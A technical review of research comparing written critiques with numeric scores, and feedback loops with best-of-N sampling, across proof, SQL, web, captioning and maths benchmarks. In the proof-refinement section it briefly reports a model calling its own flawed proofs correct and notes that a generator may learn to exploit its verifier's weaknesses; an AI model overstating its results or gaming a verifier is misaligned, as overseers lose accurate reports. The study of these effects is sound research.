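Gemma3-12B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 63.1% before training, 67.4% after training with rewards for correct choices alone, and 70.3% after training with EnGRICH. Removing q from the reward lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 only slightly, from 77.7% to 76.7%, but raised the share of correct choices with an unreliable critique from 17.1% to 25.8%, as judged by GPT-5.5 against human critiques. When two other models with fixed weights used critiques to revise answers in mathematics, programming and open-ended tasks, critiques from EnGRICH brought larger gains than those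 from the other training methods.

### Refining proofs with scores and critiques

Shao and colleagues also trained the proof generator to assess its own work. Before this training, it could improve a proof with the help of an external verifier, but it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found faults. They therefore had it write a proof followed by an analysis and a score for that proof. With the format correct, the reward is

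R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_score · R_meta,

where R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, R_score measures how closely the generator's own score matches it, and R_meta is the quality of the analysis. The following rewards assume a fully sound analysis, except in the last row, where the false score makes R_score zero.

| Proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
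| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Training rewards the model more for admitting that a proof failed than for claiming success, and most for repairing the proof. The weights then stay fixed while the model refines its proofs.

In the simpler of two refinement procedures, the model receives its previous proof and analysis and tries again until it gives itself a perfect score or has made eight attempts. Shao and colleagues ran this 32 times for each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as they allowed more attempts, and the proofs with the highest self-assigned scores scored well above average. The model could therefore improve its proofs and identify the better ones. However, their final verifier graded the proofs, and a generator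 trained to satisfy a verifier may also learn to exploit its weaknesses.

For harder contests, they used a larger search that gives the score and the critique separate jobs.

1. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times.
2. The program keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores.
3. It pairs each proof with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report faults.
4. For each pair, the model writes a refined proof, which joins the pool.
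5. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after sixteen rounds.

The method uses the scores to select which proofs to keep and the critiques to determine what to change in them. Each round can produce 512 refined proofs. Repeated checking also catches faults that a single analysis would usually miss. If each analysis independently had a 10% chance of finding a particular fault, a proof with that fault would pass all 64 analyses about 0.1% of the time. However, analyses by the same model are not independent, and a fault that the model never detects will always pass.

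Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These grades don't depend on the verifier, but Shao and colleagues give no contest result for a search of the same size without critiques, so we don't know how much refinement contributed. On the problems that the model didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs but failed to repair them, much as in *Feedback Friction*.

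## Scores and critiques compared directly

The case for critiques over scores has three premises: that text can carry more information than a number, that the information in a critique concerns the error, and that the base model can use that information.

### How much information text can carry

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study a learner that repeatedly tries something and reads feedback on it, but never sees its reward. In a feedback loop, each try is a draft. They measure difficulty by the "transfer eluder dimension", which is roughly the length of the longest series of drafts in which, for each new draft, two explanations of the task can fit all the earlier feedback but disagree about how good that draft is.

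Their main example is a hidden solution with L steps. Each step can be written in k ways, and only one sequence is correct. The last column of the table gives the size of the problem for five steps with ten options each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on a draft | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | k^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | k · L | 50 |
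| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

With pass-or-fail feedback, each failed draft rules out one of the 100,000 sequences. If the learner also reads that the error is in the first step, it can discard all 10,000 sequences that begin with that step. If the first error is in the third step, the first two steps must be right, and only 900 sequences remain.

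The gap is this large only because the reward is all or nothing. If the score were instead the number of correct steps, the learner could change one step at a time, keep whatever raises the score, and finish within 46 drafts, about as fast as if it knew where the first error was. A graded score can therefore give a learner much of the information in a critique, but only if the learner makes small, controlled changes, which a language model rarely does.

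Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from text is no harder than learning from rewards if every difference in reward can also be detected from the text. Many critiques do not meet this condition. Advice to add an example to each paragraph could apply to a poor essay or an excellent one, so a reader cannot recover the score from it. The measure is infinite when the text is random. It is also infinite for some problems in which the feedback names the best answer, so it can overstate the difficulty.

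The guarantees assume that the learner, given any explanation of the task, can tell how good each draft would be and whether the explanation fits the feedback. They also assume that, on average, the true explanation fits the critic's feedback at least as well as any other. The critic may make random mistakes, but one that regularly objects to correct SQL joins would violate this assumption.

The guarantees also apply to a particular algorithm, HELiX, which keeps track of every explanation that still fits the feedback. If one draft is best under all of them, HELiX chooses it. Otherwise it tries the draft with the highest reward under the most optimistic explanation. A loop like Self-Refine puts the history in the prompt and generates one new draft, and Xu and colleagues conjecture that this simpler procedure has no such guarantee. They tested an approximate version of HELiX with Claude 3.5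 Sonnet on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, where it earned more reward than simple prompting with the history. Both methods learned from text, so the experiment doesn't show whether scores would have worked as well.

### Whether a critique concerns the error

The critic in the theoretical example knows the hidden solution, but real critics often don't, and they can reach a correct verdict for bad reasons. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their critiques with human-written ones from HelpSteer3. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.2% for RM-R1, a specialised judge with seven billion parameters. Correct answers to mathematics problems rarely came with invalid reasoning, presumably because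 they are much harder to guess than the better of two responses.

These percentages may be somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one, but a judge can make a valid point that the human critic left out. The comparison also relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with hand labels about 90% of the time on a sample of 49.

One of their examples concerns two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly prefers the first, but says both are factually correct and the first is better structured. The human critic prefers the first because the second contains historical errors. The judge's mistake does no harm in best-of-N, because the better answer is still selected. In a revision loop, the judge's critique would lead the base model to reorganise the second answer and leave its errors in place.

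People also write critiques that are hard to act on. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li et al., 2026) used ChatGPT to sort critiques from earlier datasets by whether they contained enough information to fix the problem. In two OpenAI collections, on summaries and on questions about a text, 47% and 49% of the critiques did not. In a collection on questions about videos, 90% of the critiques that weren't empty lacked enough information. For example, one answer gives a cricketer's age when his career took off as 25, and the critique says only that the answer is incorrect, which is no more informative than a score of zero.

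To find out which properties of a critique matter, Cen and colleagues had language models degrade human critiques of video captions in different ways. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model that can process video, on each version and measured caption quality with BLEU-4, which counts the sequences of up to four words that match a reference caption.

| Critiques in the training data | BLEU-4 of the captions |
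|---|---|
| None (captions only) | 12.0 |
| Human, with a false point added or substituted | 12.1 |
| Human, with a correction missing | 12.5 |
| Human, with the faults named but not the fixes | 13.4 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro after watching the video | 12.7 |
| Human, intact | 18.2 |

One false point per critique removed almost all of the benefit. The evidence is indirect because the critiques changed the model's weights instead of its prompt, where a false critique would affect only one response. Still, it suggests that much of a critique's value lies in details that are easy to get wrong.

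A model may also fail to use a good critique. In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, models fell short of what the feedback should have allowed, even when the critics knew the answers. Comparing scores and critiques in the same loop tests all three premises together.

### The Sketch2Code comparison

Chakraborty and colleagues come closest to comparing scores and critiques directly. In their Sketch2Code experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the layout score measures how well the positions of buttons, images and blocks of text match those on a reference page. For each kind of element, it divides the area that the two versions share by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half would score one third.

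A single page from Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 17.9 out of 100 for layout. The table shows the results when the model wrote two, four or six pages for each drawing.

| Method | Feedback in the prompt | Two pages | Four pages | Six pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Self-critique | 19.51 | 19.97 | 19.89 |
| The benchmark's own loop | Critique from a judge | 19.41 | 20.41 | 21.43 |
| Best-of-N | None | 21.45 | 24.02 | 25.75 |
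| Iterative Agent Decoding (IAD) | Best and worst pages | 24.78 | 25.97 | 26.75 |
| IAD with critiques | Best and worst pages, critique from a judge | 24.66 | 26.61 | 27.95 |

Both loops that relied on critiques alone did worse than best-of-N, which gave the model no feedback. Self-Refine gained about two points with its first revision and almost nothing afterwards. The self-critiques that Chakraborty and colleagues print are mostly vague. In the first, the model writes that the page's structure and styling do not reflect the drawing, but it does not name an element that is out of place. Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that the model struggles to compare a hand drawing with a finished page because the two look so different.

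The last two rows allow a fairer comparison, because both versions of IAD select pages by layout score and show the model its best and worst pages. With two pages, adding the judge's critique made almost no difference (24.66 against 24.78), although the paper's text puts the gain at two to four points at this stage. With six pages, the critique added 1.2 points. IAD without critiques beat best-of-N by 3.3 points with two pages and 1.0 with six. The table has no error margins, so differences of about a point could be due to chance.

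The layout score is also an unusually good source of feedback because it comes from comparing a page with the correct one, whereas a reward model has to estimate quality from the prompt and the response. The methods in the table are judged by this same score, and Best-of-N and both versions of IAD use it to choose their final page. Self-Refine evidently does not, since its score fell slightly between four and six pages. Much of the gap between the critique-only loops and the other methods may therefore come from how the final page is chosen, regardless of the quality of the critiques.

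The critiques have a similar advantage because the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compares each page with the reference page. Chakraborty and colleagues call its feedback "oracle" feedback for this reason. Its advice sometimes includes pieces of HTML, up to a limit of about 200 tokens, so it can reveal parts of the solution. The judge is also larger than the model that writes the pages, and it requires an extra call for each page. A user with only a drawing can't supply this score or these critiques. The experiment therefore compares scores and critiques in the best case for both, where the feedback is based on a known answer.

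Text and image similarity to the reference page provide a partial check because neither was used for selection. With six pages, IAD beat best-of-N by 2.0 points on text and 1.5 on images, so its advantage was not limited to the score it selected for. The critiques raised text and image similarity by 0.5 and 0.4 points with four pages, but changed them by only 0.1 and −0.1 with six. The judge was prompted to concentrate on layout, which may explain why the critiques' gain with six pages appears only in layout.

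### The low-temperature test

IAD could beat best-of-N just because it happened to draw a better variety of pages. To rule this out, Chakraborty and colleagues lowered the temperature, which controls how random sampling is, from 0.6 to between 0 and 0.1. At such settings the model almost always picks the most likely token, so drafts from the same prompt are nearly identical and best-of-N has little to choose from.

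Best-of-N stopped improving after two pages, at a layout score of about 21.9, while IAD continued to improve and reached about 26. IAD's prompt changes each round, so even a model without randomness can write a new page. The gains therefore don't depend on random variation, and the feedback must have steered the model towards higher-scoring pages.

IAD's four-point lead over best-of-N at low temperature overstates its advantage in ordinary use. Low temperature removes the variety that best-of-N depends on, so nobody who wanted good results from best-of-N would choose it. At a temperature of 0.6, best-of-6 scores 25.75, one point below IAD at that temperature and almost the same as IAD at low temperature.

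The test also does not show which part of the feedback helped. Any earlier page in the prompt would have changed the next one, and the program would have kept the new page if it scored higher. Repeating the test with the "best" and "worst" labels swapped would show how much the ranking contributes. TPO's control removed only the rejected response, so it isolates the effect of a comparison more closely, though it measured that effect by reward score.

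### One judge for selection and revision

Wang and colleagues tested whether a judge is more useful for choosing responses or for criticising them. They trained two judges with seven billion parameters each. One was rewarded only for choosing the better response. The other, called RM-NLHF, received a bonus if it chose correctly and the main points of its critique matched those of a human critic. Where no human critique existed, another model estimated the bonus.

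For best-of-N, a judge compared responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in a knockout tournament and returned the winner. For revision, RM-NLHF picked the two best responses, one of the two judges criticised them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new response. Gemini's prompt allowed only changes that followed from the critiques. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | Arena-Hard 2 |
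|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 62.9% | 77.1% | 3.4% |
| Best of 8, choice-only judge | 66.0% | 75.0% | 4.3% |
| Best of 8, RM-NLHF | 67.6% | 86.0% | 4.6% |
| Revision, critiques from the choice-only judge | 67.0% | 82.3% | 6.6% |
| Revision, critiques from RM-NLHF | 68.4% | 87.2% | 7.0% |

With RM-NLHF as the judge, revision did better than best-of-8 on all three benchmarks. It solved only four more problems out of 500 in mathematics and two more out of 164 in programming, but on Arena-Hard's open-ended requests, the score rose by half.

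But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a far stronger model than the one that wrote the original responses. Its low score on MATH-500 suggests that it mostly followed the prompt instead of solving the problems itself. On open-ended requests, though, a stronger model can improve a response more while following the same critique, and judges may reward the better prose. To separate the effect of the critique from that of the editor, Gemini would have to revise the same responses without a critique, or the seven-billion-parameter model would have to make the revisions.

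Comparing the two judges' critiques avoids this problem, because the responses came from the same selection and the same editor revised them. Revisions based on RM-NLHF's critiques scored 1.4 points higher in mathematics, 4.9 in programming and 0.5 on Arena-Hard. The choice-only judge relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", while RM-NLHF more often used words like "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated". Better critiques evidently produce better revisions, but it remains uncertain whether using a judge for revision is better than using it for selection.

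### Selection and revision of video captions

Cen and colleagues avoid the problem of a stronger editor by using one model, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained on the intact human critiques, to write, score, criticise and revise captions. In pairs of captions from before and after human-guided correction, the model gave the corrected one the higher score 89.8% of the time.

They compared several procedures at N = 1, 4, 8 and 16. In the first three rows of the table, the program returns the one of N captions with the highest reward score. In the last two, it revises one caption N times and returns the final version without using the scorer.

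| Procedure | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select among N fresh captions | 17.1 | 20.4 | 22.8 | 25.1 |
| Select among N revisions of one caption, no critiques | 16.2 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 21.2 |
| Select among N revisions of one caption, a critique for each | 15.5 | 18.5 | 20.1 | 21.0 |
| Revise N times in sequence, no critiques | 15.9 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| Revise N times in sequence, with critiques | 16.0 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 18.4 |

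Plain best-of-N was clearly best from N = 4 onwards, and it also required the least generated text. Sampling sixteen fresh captions takes sixteen generations and reaches 25.1, while eight rounds of critique and revision take seventeen generations, counting each critique as one, and reach 18.1.

Sequential revision did badly here largely because it had no way to reject a bad revision. IAD and TPO would have scored each new caption and kept the best. Cen and colleagues did not test such a loop, so their result is evidence against unfiltered revision but does not show how a loop with a scorer would have done. BLEU-4 also rewards matching the wording of the reference caption, which a model trained on similar captions can do without any critique.

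Rows that differ only in whether the model wrote a critique before revising show the effect of critiques. When the scorer chose among revisions, critiques made almost no difference (21.0 against 21.2 at N = 16). In sequential revision, they added 0.9 points. The first column gives an estimate of chance variation. With N = 1, the model writes one caption and revises it once in both the parallel and sequential procedures, yet their results differ by 0.3 points without critiques and 0.5 with them. A difference of 0.2 is therefore within chance variation, and 0.9 is not much larger.

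Critiques did better in a further procedure, in which the model writes one caption and N critiques of it, a scorer trained to evaluate critiques picks the best critique, and the model revises the caption once. BLEU-4 rose from 15.2 with one critique to 20.1 with the best of sixteen. A fresh caption scored 17.1, so revising with an unselected critique made the caption worse, while revising with the best of sixteen improved it by about three points. The revision step was the same each time, so the base model must have been able to use a good critique. Choosing among sixteen fresh captions still gave a better result with slightly less generated text.

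## Feedback loops against best-of-N at equal compute

A feedback loop that writes four drafts uses more computation than best-of-4. It evaluates drafts along the way, and its later prompts include earlier drafts and feedback, whereas best-of-4 sends the same short prompt four times. Extra computation can improve results even without feedback, so a fair test gives both methods the same budget. The result can then depend on the unit used to measure that budget.

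### Units of compute

The simplest unit is the response, which leaves out critiques altogether. Counting calls includes them, but gives a critique of 100 tokens the same weight as a web page of 2,000. Generated tokens reflect length but not the text that a model reads, and loops read far more than best-of-N does. Counting all tokens corrects this. Arithmetic operations also reflect the size of each model, which matters when a small reward model or a large judge does the evaluation. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, use a common approximation for the operations in one call:

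operations ≈ 2 · P · (T_in + T_out)

Here P is the number of parameters, T_in is the number of tokens the model reads, and T_out is the number it generates. Waiting time is separate because it depends on how many steps must run one after another.

Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) shows how much the choice of compute unit matters. At its usual setting (N = 5, D = 2), it makes 15 calls for responses and four for explanations and instructions. Suppose, using invented lengths, that a request has 50 tokens, a first draft 400, a revision 600, an explanation 200 and a set of instructions 300. Each explanation call takes the request and two responses as input. Each instruction call takes the request, the best response and the explanation, and each revision call takes the request, the best response and the instructions. The base model has 70 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter reward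 model scores each response once.

| Unit | TPO, N = 5, D = 2 | Best of 30 | Best of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Calls to the base model | 19 | 30 | 60 |
| Tokens the base model generates | 9,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| All tokens of the base model | 21,150 | 13,500 | 27,000 |
| PetaFLOPs, with the reward model | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Tokens generated in sequence | 2,600 | 400 | 400 |

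TPO generates fewer tokens than best-of-30 but uses more tokens in total. Best-of-N uses as much compute as TPO at 15 samples if compute is measured in responses, 19 if in calls, about 22 if in generated tokens and 47 if in all tokens. With enough hardware to run the samples in parallel, best-of-N is faster at any of these sizes.

Counting all tokens equally somewhat disadvantages feedback loops. A model can read many tokens at once but has to generate them one by one, so reading takes less time. Commercial services also tend to charge less for it.

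### TPO against larger samples

In a comparison by Li and colleagues, a GPT-4-based judge preferred the response from this setting of TPO to best-of-30's in 65.2% of cases and to best-of-60's in 57.5%. With the invented lengths, best-of-60 has the larger budget in every unit except waiting time, so the 57.5% result is good evidence for the loop. But its budget is only modestly larger when all tokens are counted. The example leaves out the fixed instructions in TPO's prompts, and if these averaged more than about 420 tokens per feedback or revision call, TPO would use more tokens than best-of-60.

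The paper estimates that each request takes 9.3 petaFLOPs, but it gives no matching estimate for best-of-N, so this figure isn't enough to compare the two methods' compute. It equals about sixteen passes over 4,096 tokens, the maximum length allowed, so it is probably closer to an upper limit than to the compute a typical request uses.

Li and colleagues used a small sample, and it is unclear whether they drew 100 requests in total from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF or 100 from each. With 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error around 57.5% is nearly ten points, so the lead over best-of-60 could be due to chance. With 300, the margin is under six points and the lead would just exceed it. The lead over best-of-30 exceeds the margin in either case.

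The judge may also have favored longer responses, which probably explains part of TPO's gains on AlpacaEval 2. Best-of-N can only select from responses of the usual length, so a length-controlled win rate would make the comparison more convincing.

### SQL queries, code and online shopping

Chakraborty and colleagues measure compute for Iterative Agent Decoding (IAD) in calls to the model, which omits some of the compute the loop uses. In Sketch2Code, for example, the excerpts from earlier pages add roughly one page's worth of tokens to a run of six. IAD led best-of-N by one point after six pages, and giving best-of-N a seventh page might have closed most of the gap.

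On the SQL benchmark BIRD, a query counts as correct if it returns the same results as the reference query. The base model drafts a query, and a judge predicts its score and writes advice for a revision. After several rounds, the program keeps the query with the highest predicted score. It can repeat this procedure to collect several queries, run them, and choose one from the largest group of queries that returned identical results.

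IAD reached 68.05% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 65.97% with GPT-4o. E-SQL, an earlier method that also used GPT-4o, reached 65.58%. These figures are for complete systems with unmatched compute budgets, and IAD's result includes majority voting.

Chakraborty and colleagues also plot IAD against best-of-N with the same Gemini models and report higher accuracy for IAD with fewer calls. They don't specify which verifier chose the best-of-N answer. If it was the same judge that IAD used, the two methods selected answers in the same way, and IAD also had the judge's written advice. That advantage would be fair, since the judge isn't described as having access to the correct query. If the verifier was weaker, part of IAD's lead came from better selection. The compute budget should also include the judge's calls. One draft and three revisions take four calls to write queries and at least three to criticise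 them, so counting only the queries would miss almost half of the calls.

IAD also did better than its baselines at low budgets on InterCode, a set of programming tasks in which a model can run its code and read the output. Because that output is outside information, a strict baseline would also run each independent attempt and use the results to choose among them.

The unequal information is easiest to see on WebShop, a simulated online shop. An agent receives a request for a product, such as men's black loafers in size 10.5 with rubber soles for under $60, then searches, clicks and buys. It succeeds if the product it buys meets every condition.

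| Method | Success with Gemini 1.5 Pro | Success with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 29.3% | 40.3% |
| Three attempts, self-consistency | 30.31% | 41.09% |
| IAD, three feedback steps | 38.3% | 44.68% |

The baseline selects by self-consistency and has no verifier, although Chakraborty and colleagues call it a form of best-of-N. IAD's actions benefit from feedback, but the researchers don't identify its source on this task. IAD's 3.6-point lead with GPT-4o therefore combines the effects of revising and of having an evaluator. Separating these effects would require a baseline in which IAD's evaluator chooses among three independent attempts. The budgets also differ, since three feedback steps require calls for the feedback as well as for the revised actions.

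Self-consistency is also a weak alternative here because it relies on several attempts agreeing, and an agent can word the same search in many ways. Feedback is a more natural fit because some failures show clearly what went wrong. In one failed attempt to buy almonds, the agent repeatedly got an error for trying to search on a page without a search button. A feedback loop can include this error in the next prompt, while an independent attempt can repeat the mistake.

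With Gemini 1.5 Pro, IAD raised complete successes by nine points but lowered the progress rate, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, from 73.5% to 71%.

On Sketch2Code, IAD's advantage shrank as the number of generated pages increased. It was also smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro than with the weaker 1.5 models. Both trends fit the coverage argument from the first section, since a larger sample or a better model is more likely to produce a good response without feedback. On these tasks, IAD's lead with Gemini 1.5 at two or three calls is therefore weak evidence that it would lead with a newer model and a larger budget.

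### Repeated sampling at the same token cost

TPO's gains came with an outside score, and IAD's came with a score or feedback from a judge. Loops that rely on the base model's own evaluation have done worse at equal compute. In 2024, Wang et al. (not the Wang et al. who trained RM-NLHF) compared seven reasoning strategies on six datasets, with models ranging from Mistral-7B to GPT-4. They capped each strategy at 20 calls or 10,000 tokens, including input tokens, and found that self-consistency often beat more elaborate strategies. However, they used only 100 questions per dataset and gave no error margins.

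*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison with error margins. It tested Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500. It compared a majority-voting baseline with methods including Self-Refine, Reflexion, a debate between three copies of the model, and best-of-8 with the base model as its own judge. No method received the correct answers or any other outside feedback.

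Mirzaei first builds a curve of majority-voting accuracy against tokens generated. For each question, the model writes 16 independent answers. A program draws N of them at random, takes the most frequent answer and adds up the tokens. It repeats this 200 times for each of eight values of N from 1 to 16. Mirzaei then measures how many tokens another method generates per question, including critiques, and uses the curve to find the accuracy of majority voting at that token count.

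With the 7B model on MATH-500, for example, Self-Refine generated 2,627 tokens per question, about as many as five ordinary answers. It got 66.7% right, while majority voting with the same compute got 73.0%. A method's compute often falls between the amounts used at two values of N, so Mirzaei draws straight lines between the measured points. Because the true curve flattens, these lines run slightly below it, which favours the methods under test.

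The table gives each method's accuracy minus that of majority voting with the same compute, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that remain significant after a correction for testing several methods in the same setting. "Forced" Reflexion always makes three further attempts.

| Model and benchmark | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-8, self-judged | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
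| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7* | −5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0* | −8.1* | −5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7* | −5.3* | −4.9 | −2.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1* | −2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6* | −5.5* | −2.6 | not tested |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3* | −10.1* | −2.4 | not tested |

All 18 differences in the first three columns, where the model inspects its own output, are negative. Across all 36 comparisons in the study, no method was reliably better than majority voting.

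Self-Refine lost to voting because its revisions didn't raise accuracy, whereas voting with the same number of tokens would have. It used about five to six times as many tokens as a single answer at temperature 0, but its accuracy was identical in five of the six settings and 2.6 points lower in the sixth. Either the revisions rarely changed an answer, or the repairs and new errors cancelled out.

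Reflexion needed the forced version because it normally retries only when the model judges its answer wrong. The 1.5B model judged all 300 of its answers correct, so it never retried. Reflexion still scored up to 3.9 points above the curve and so appeared to use its compute well, although it had produced only one answer per question. A benchmark score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the loop ran. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions.

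### How reliable the differences are

To estimate the uncertainty, Mirzaei resampled the 150 questions 10,000 times and recalculated each difference. With several methods in every setting, one may look bad by chance. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Ten differences remained significant after correction within each setting, but only two after correction across all 36 comparisons. With 150 questions, the tests can typically detect differences of five or six points, so they could miss smaller benefits or losses.

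The 18 negative results are weaker evidence than 18 independent experiments would be, because methods in the same setting share their questions and their baseline. Mirzaei also formed this group of three methods after correcting a scoring error in best-of-8. The group chosen in advance included debate instead of best-of-8 and was below the curve in all 16 of its comparisons. A more cautious test, which counts the six settings instead of the comparisons, gives a p-value of 0.016 for that group.

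A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some MATH-500 solutions before the final answer, and these counted as errors. Methods that produce one final solution lost many answers this way, while a vote needs only some of its samples to finish. Mirzaei therefore repeated the 7B analysis on the 109 questions that every method had answered. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Self-judged best-of-8 went from 2.4 points below majority voting to 2.7 above it, a significant lead. These questions are easier than average, so neither analysis is clearly better, but the result for best-of-8 at 7B evidently depends on the token limit.

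Changing the unit of compute would not have helped the feedback loops. Self-judged best-of-8 reads more tokens than it generates, because the judge must read eight full solutions. When Mirzaei counted all tokens, the deficit of self-judged best-of-8 with the 3B model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Self-Refine and Reflexion also reread earlier text, and their rounds must run in sequence.

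### Judging and counting the same answers

Two procedures that use equal compute can still differ in many ways, so Mirzaei also compared two ways of choosing from the same eight answers: either the base model reads all eight and picks the best, or a program takes a majority vote.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Majority vote | Questions where the choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 of 150 |
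| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 of 150 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 of 150 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 of 150 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 of 150 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 of 150 |

Majority voting did significantly better with the two smaller models, but the difference with the 7B model could be due to chance. The gap closed mainly because the 7B model's choice agreed with the majority more often. When exactly one of the two choices was right, it was usually still the majority's. The 7B model's choice was right in one of five such cases on GSM8K and two of six on MATH-500, far too few cases to predict how a larger model would do.

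The smallest model was weak partly because it favoured the first answer in the list, which it picked about three-quarters of the time. Prompting it to score each answer separately might avoid this, but Mirzaei tested only one prompt. Mirzaei also notes earlier work in which a verifier trained for the purpose beat majority voting at about 7B parameters.

The test measures only selection, not the value of a critique. It still helps explain the other results, because a model that can't identify which of its answers is right will also have trouble selecting which answers to revise.

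Repeated sampling also works best in mathematics, because a program can count identical answers. Two essays or two web pages are almost never identical, so majority voting isn't an option for the open-ended requests on which TPO beat best-of-N. The two results therefore don't conflict. TPO used a reward model to rank its drafts and was compared with best-of-N, which depended on the same kind of score. Mirzaei's loops had no outside information and were compared with majority voting.

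### Refinement with the same number of first drafts

Bilal and colleagues report the opposite result on mathematics, also without outside feedback. Their method refines each of eight independent solutions in four rounds. In every round, the base model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. The final answer comes from a majority vote over the eight refined solutions.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives an estimate of how many independent samples could have been generated with the compute used for refinement. The estimate is based on the published differences in compute and the assumption that a sampled answer takes as much compute as a single answer at temperature 0. The two amounts were nearly equal in Mirzaei's experiments.

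| Base model | Majority of 8 | Best of 8, reward model | Refined, majority of 8 | Samples at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% | about 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% | about 270 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% | about 170 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% | about 190 |

Refinement outperforms majority voting with the same number of first drafts, but it takes 104 calls (8 for the first drafts and 96 for the refinement), against 8 for majority voting. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't an equal-budget comparison, which would require majority voting with as many samples as the last column gives.

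They report a compute-normalised gain instead, which divides the increase in accuracy by the additional computation. Compared with majority voting, refinement gained 2.1 points per petaFLOP with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 17.1 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. This measure is positive for any method that improves accuracy by using more computation, so a positive value doesn't show that refinement is a good use of that computation. Applying the same formula to the step from one answer to majority voting over eight gives about 5.8 points per petaFLOP with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 7.3 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. By this measure, voting had the higher gain for every model except Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first few samples usually bring the largest gains, though, so the voting rates don't predict what another hundred samples would add.

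More refinement did not reliably help either. On AMC, a set of competition problems each worth 2.5 percentage points, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% after two rounds and 42.5% after four. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 32.5% both with ten solutions and two rounds, which takes 70 calls, and with eight solutions and four rounds, which takes 104.

Bilal and colleagues tested whether the critiques mattered by having the model correct each solution without one. Average accuracy fell from 44.6% to 42.7% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 25.7% to 21.9% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. In both cases, about two-thirds of the gain over majority voting remained, so the critiques account for at most a third of it. Even this share is uncertain, because some of the benchmarks are so small that one problem changes the score by 2.5 or 3.3 points, and because removing the critiques presumably also removed 32 of the 104 calls. A fairer test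 would use those calls for something else. A refined solution takes thirteen calls with critiques and nine without, so the calls needed for eight solutions with critiques could produce eleven without.

The largest gain may have little to do with finding errors. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.4% with majority voting to 58.0% with refinement, and refinement without critiques still reached 55.6%. Mirzaei's 1.5B model, which was trained to follow instructions, also reached 58.0% on 150 of these problems just by voting over eight samples. Refinement may mainly have given Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had less of this training, more chances to finish its solution and state the answer in the expected form.

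An example in the paper raises similar doubts about the critiques. The task is to find an angle whose correct value is 28°, and the solution already gives this answer before the critique. The critique objects to the reasoning and proposes the equation 124° + x + 90° = 180°, which would make the angle −34°. The correction does not use this equation and again gives 28°. Bilal and colleagues present the critique as the decisive step, although following it would have made a correct answer wrong.

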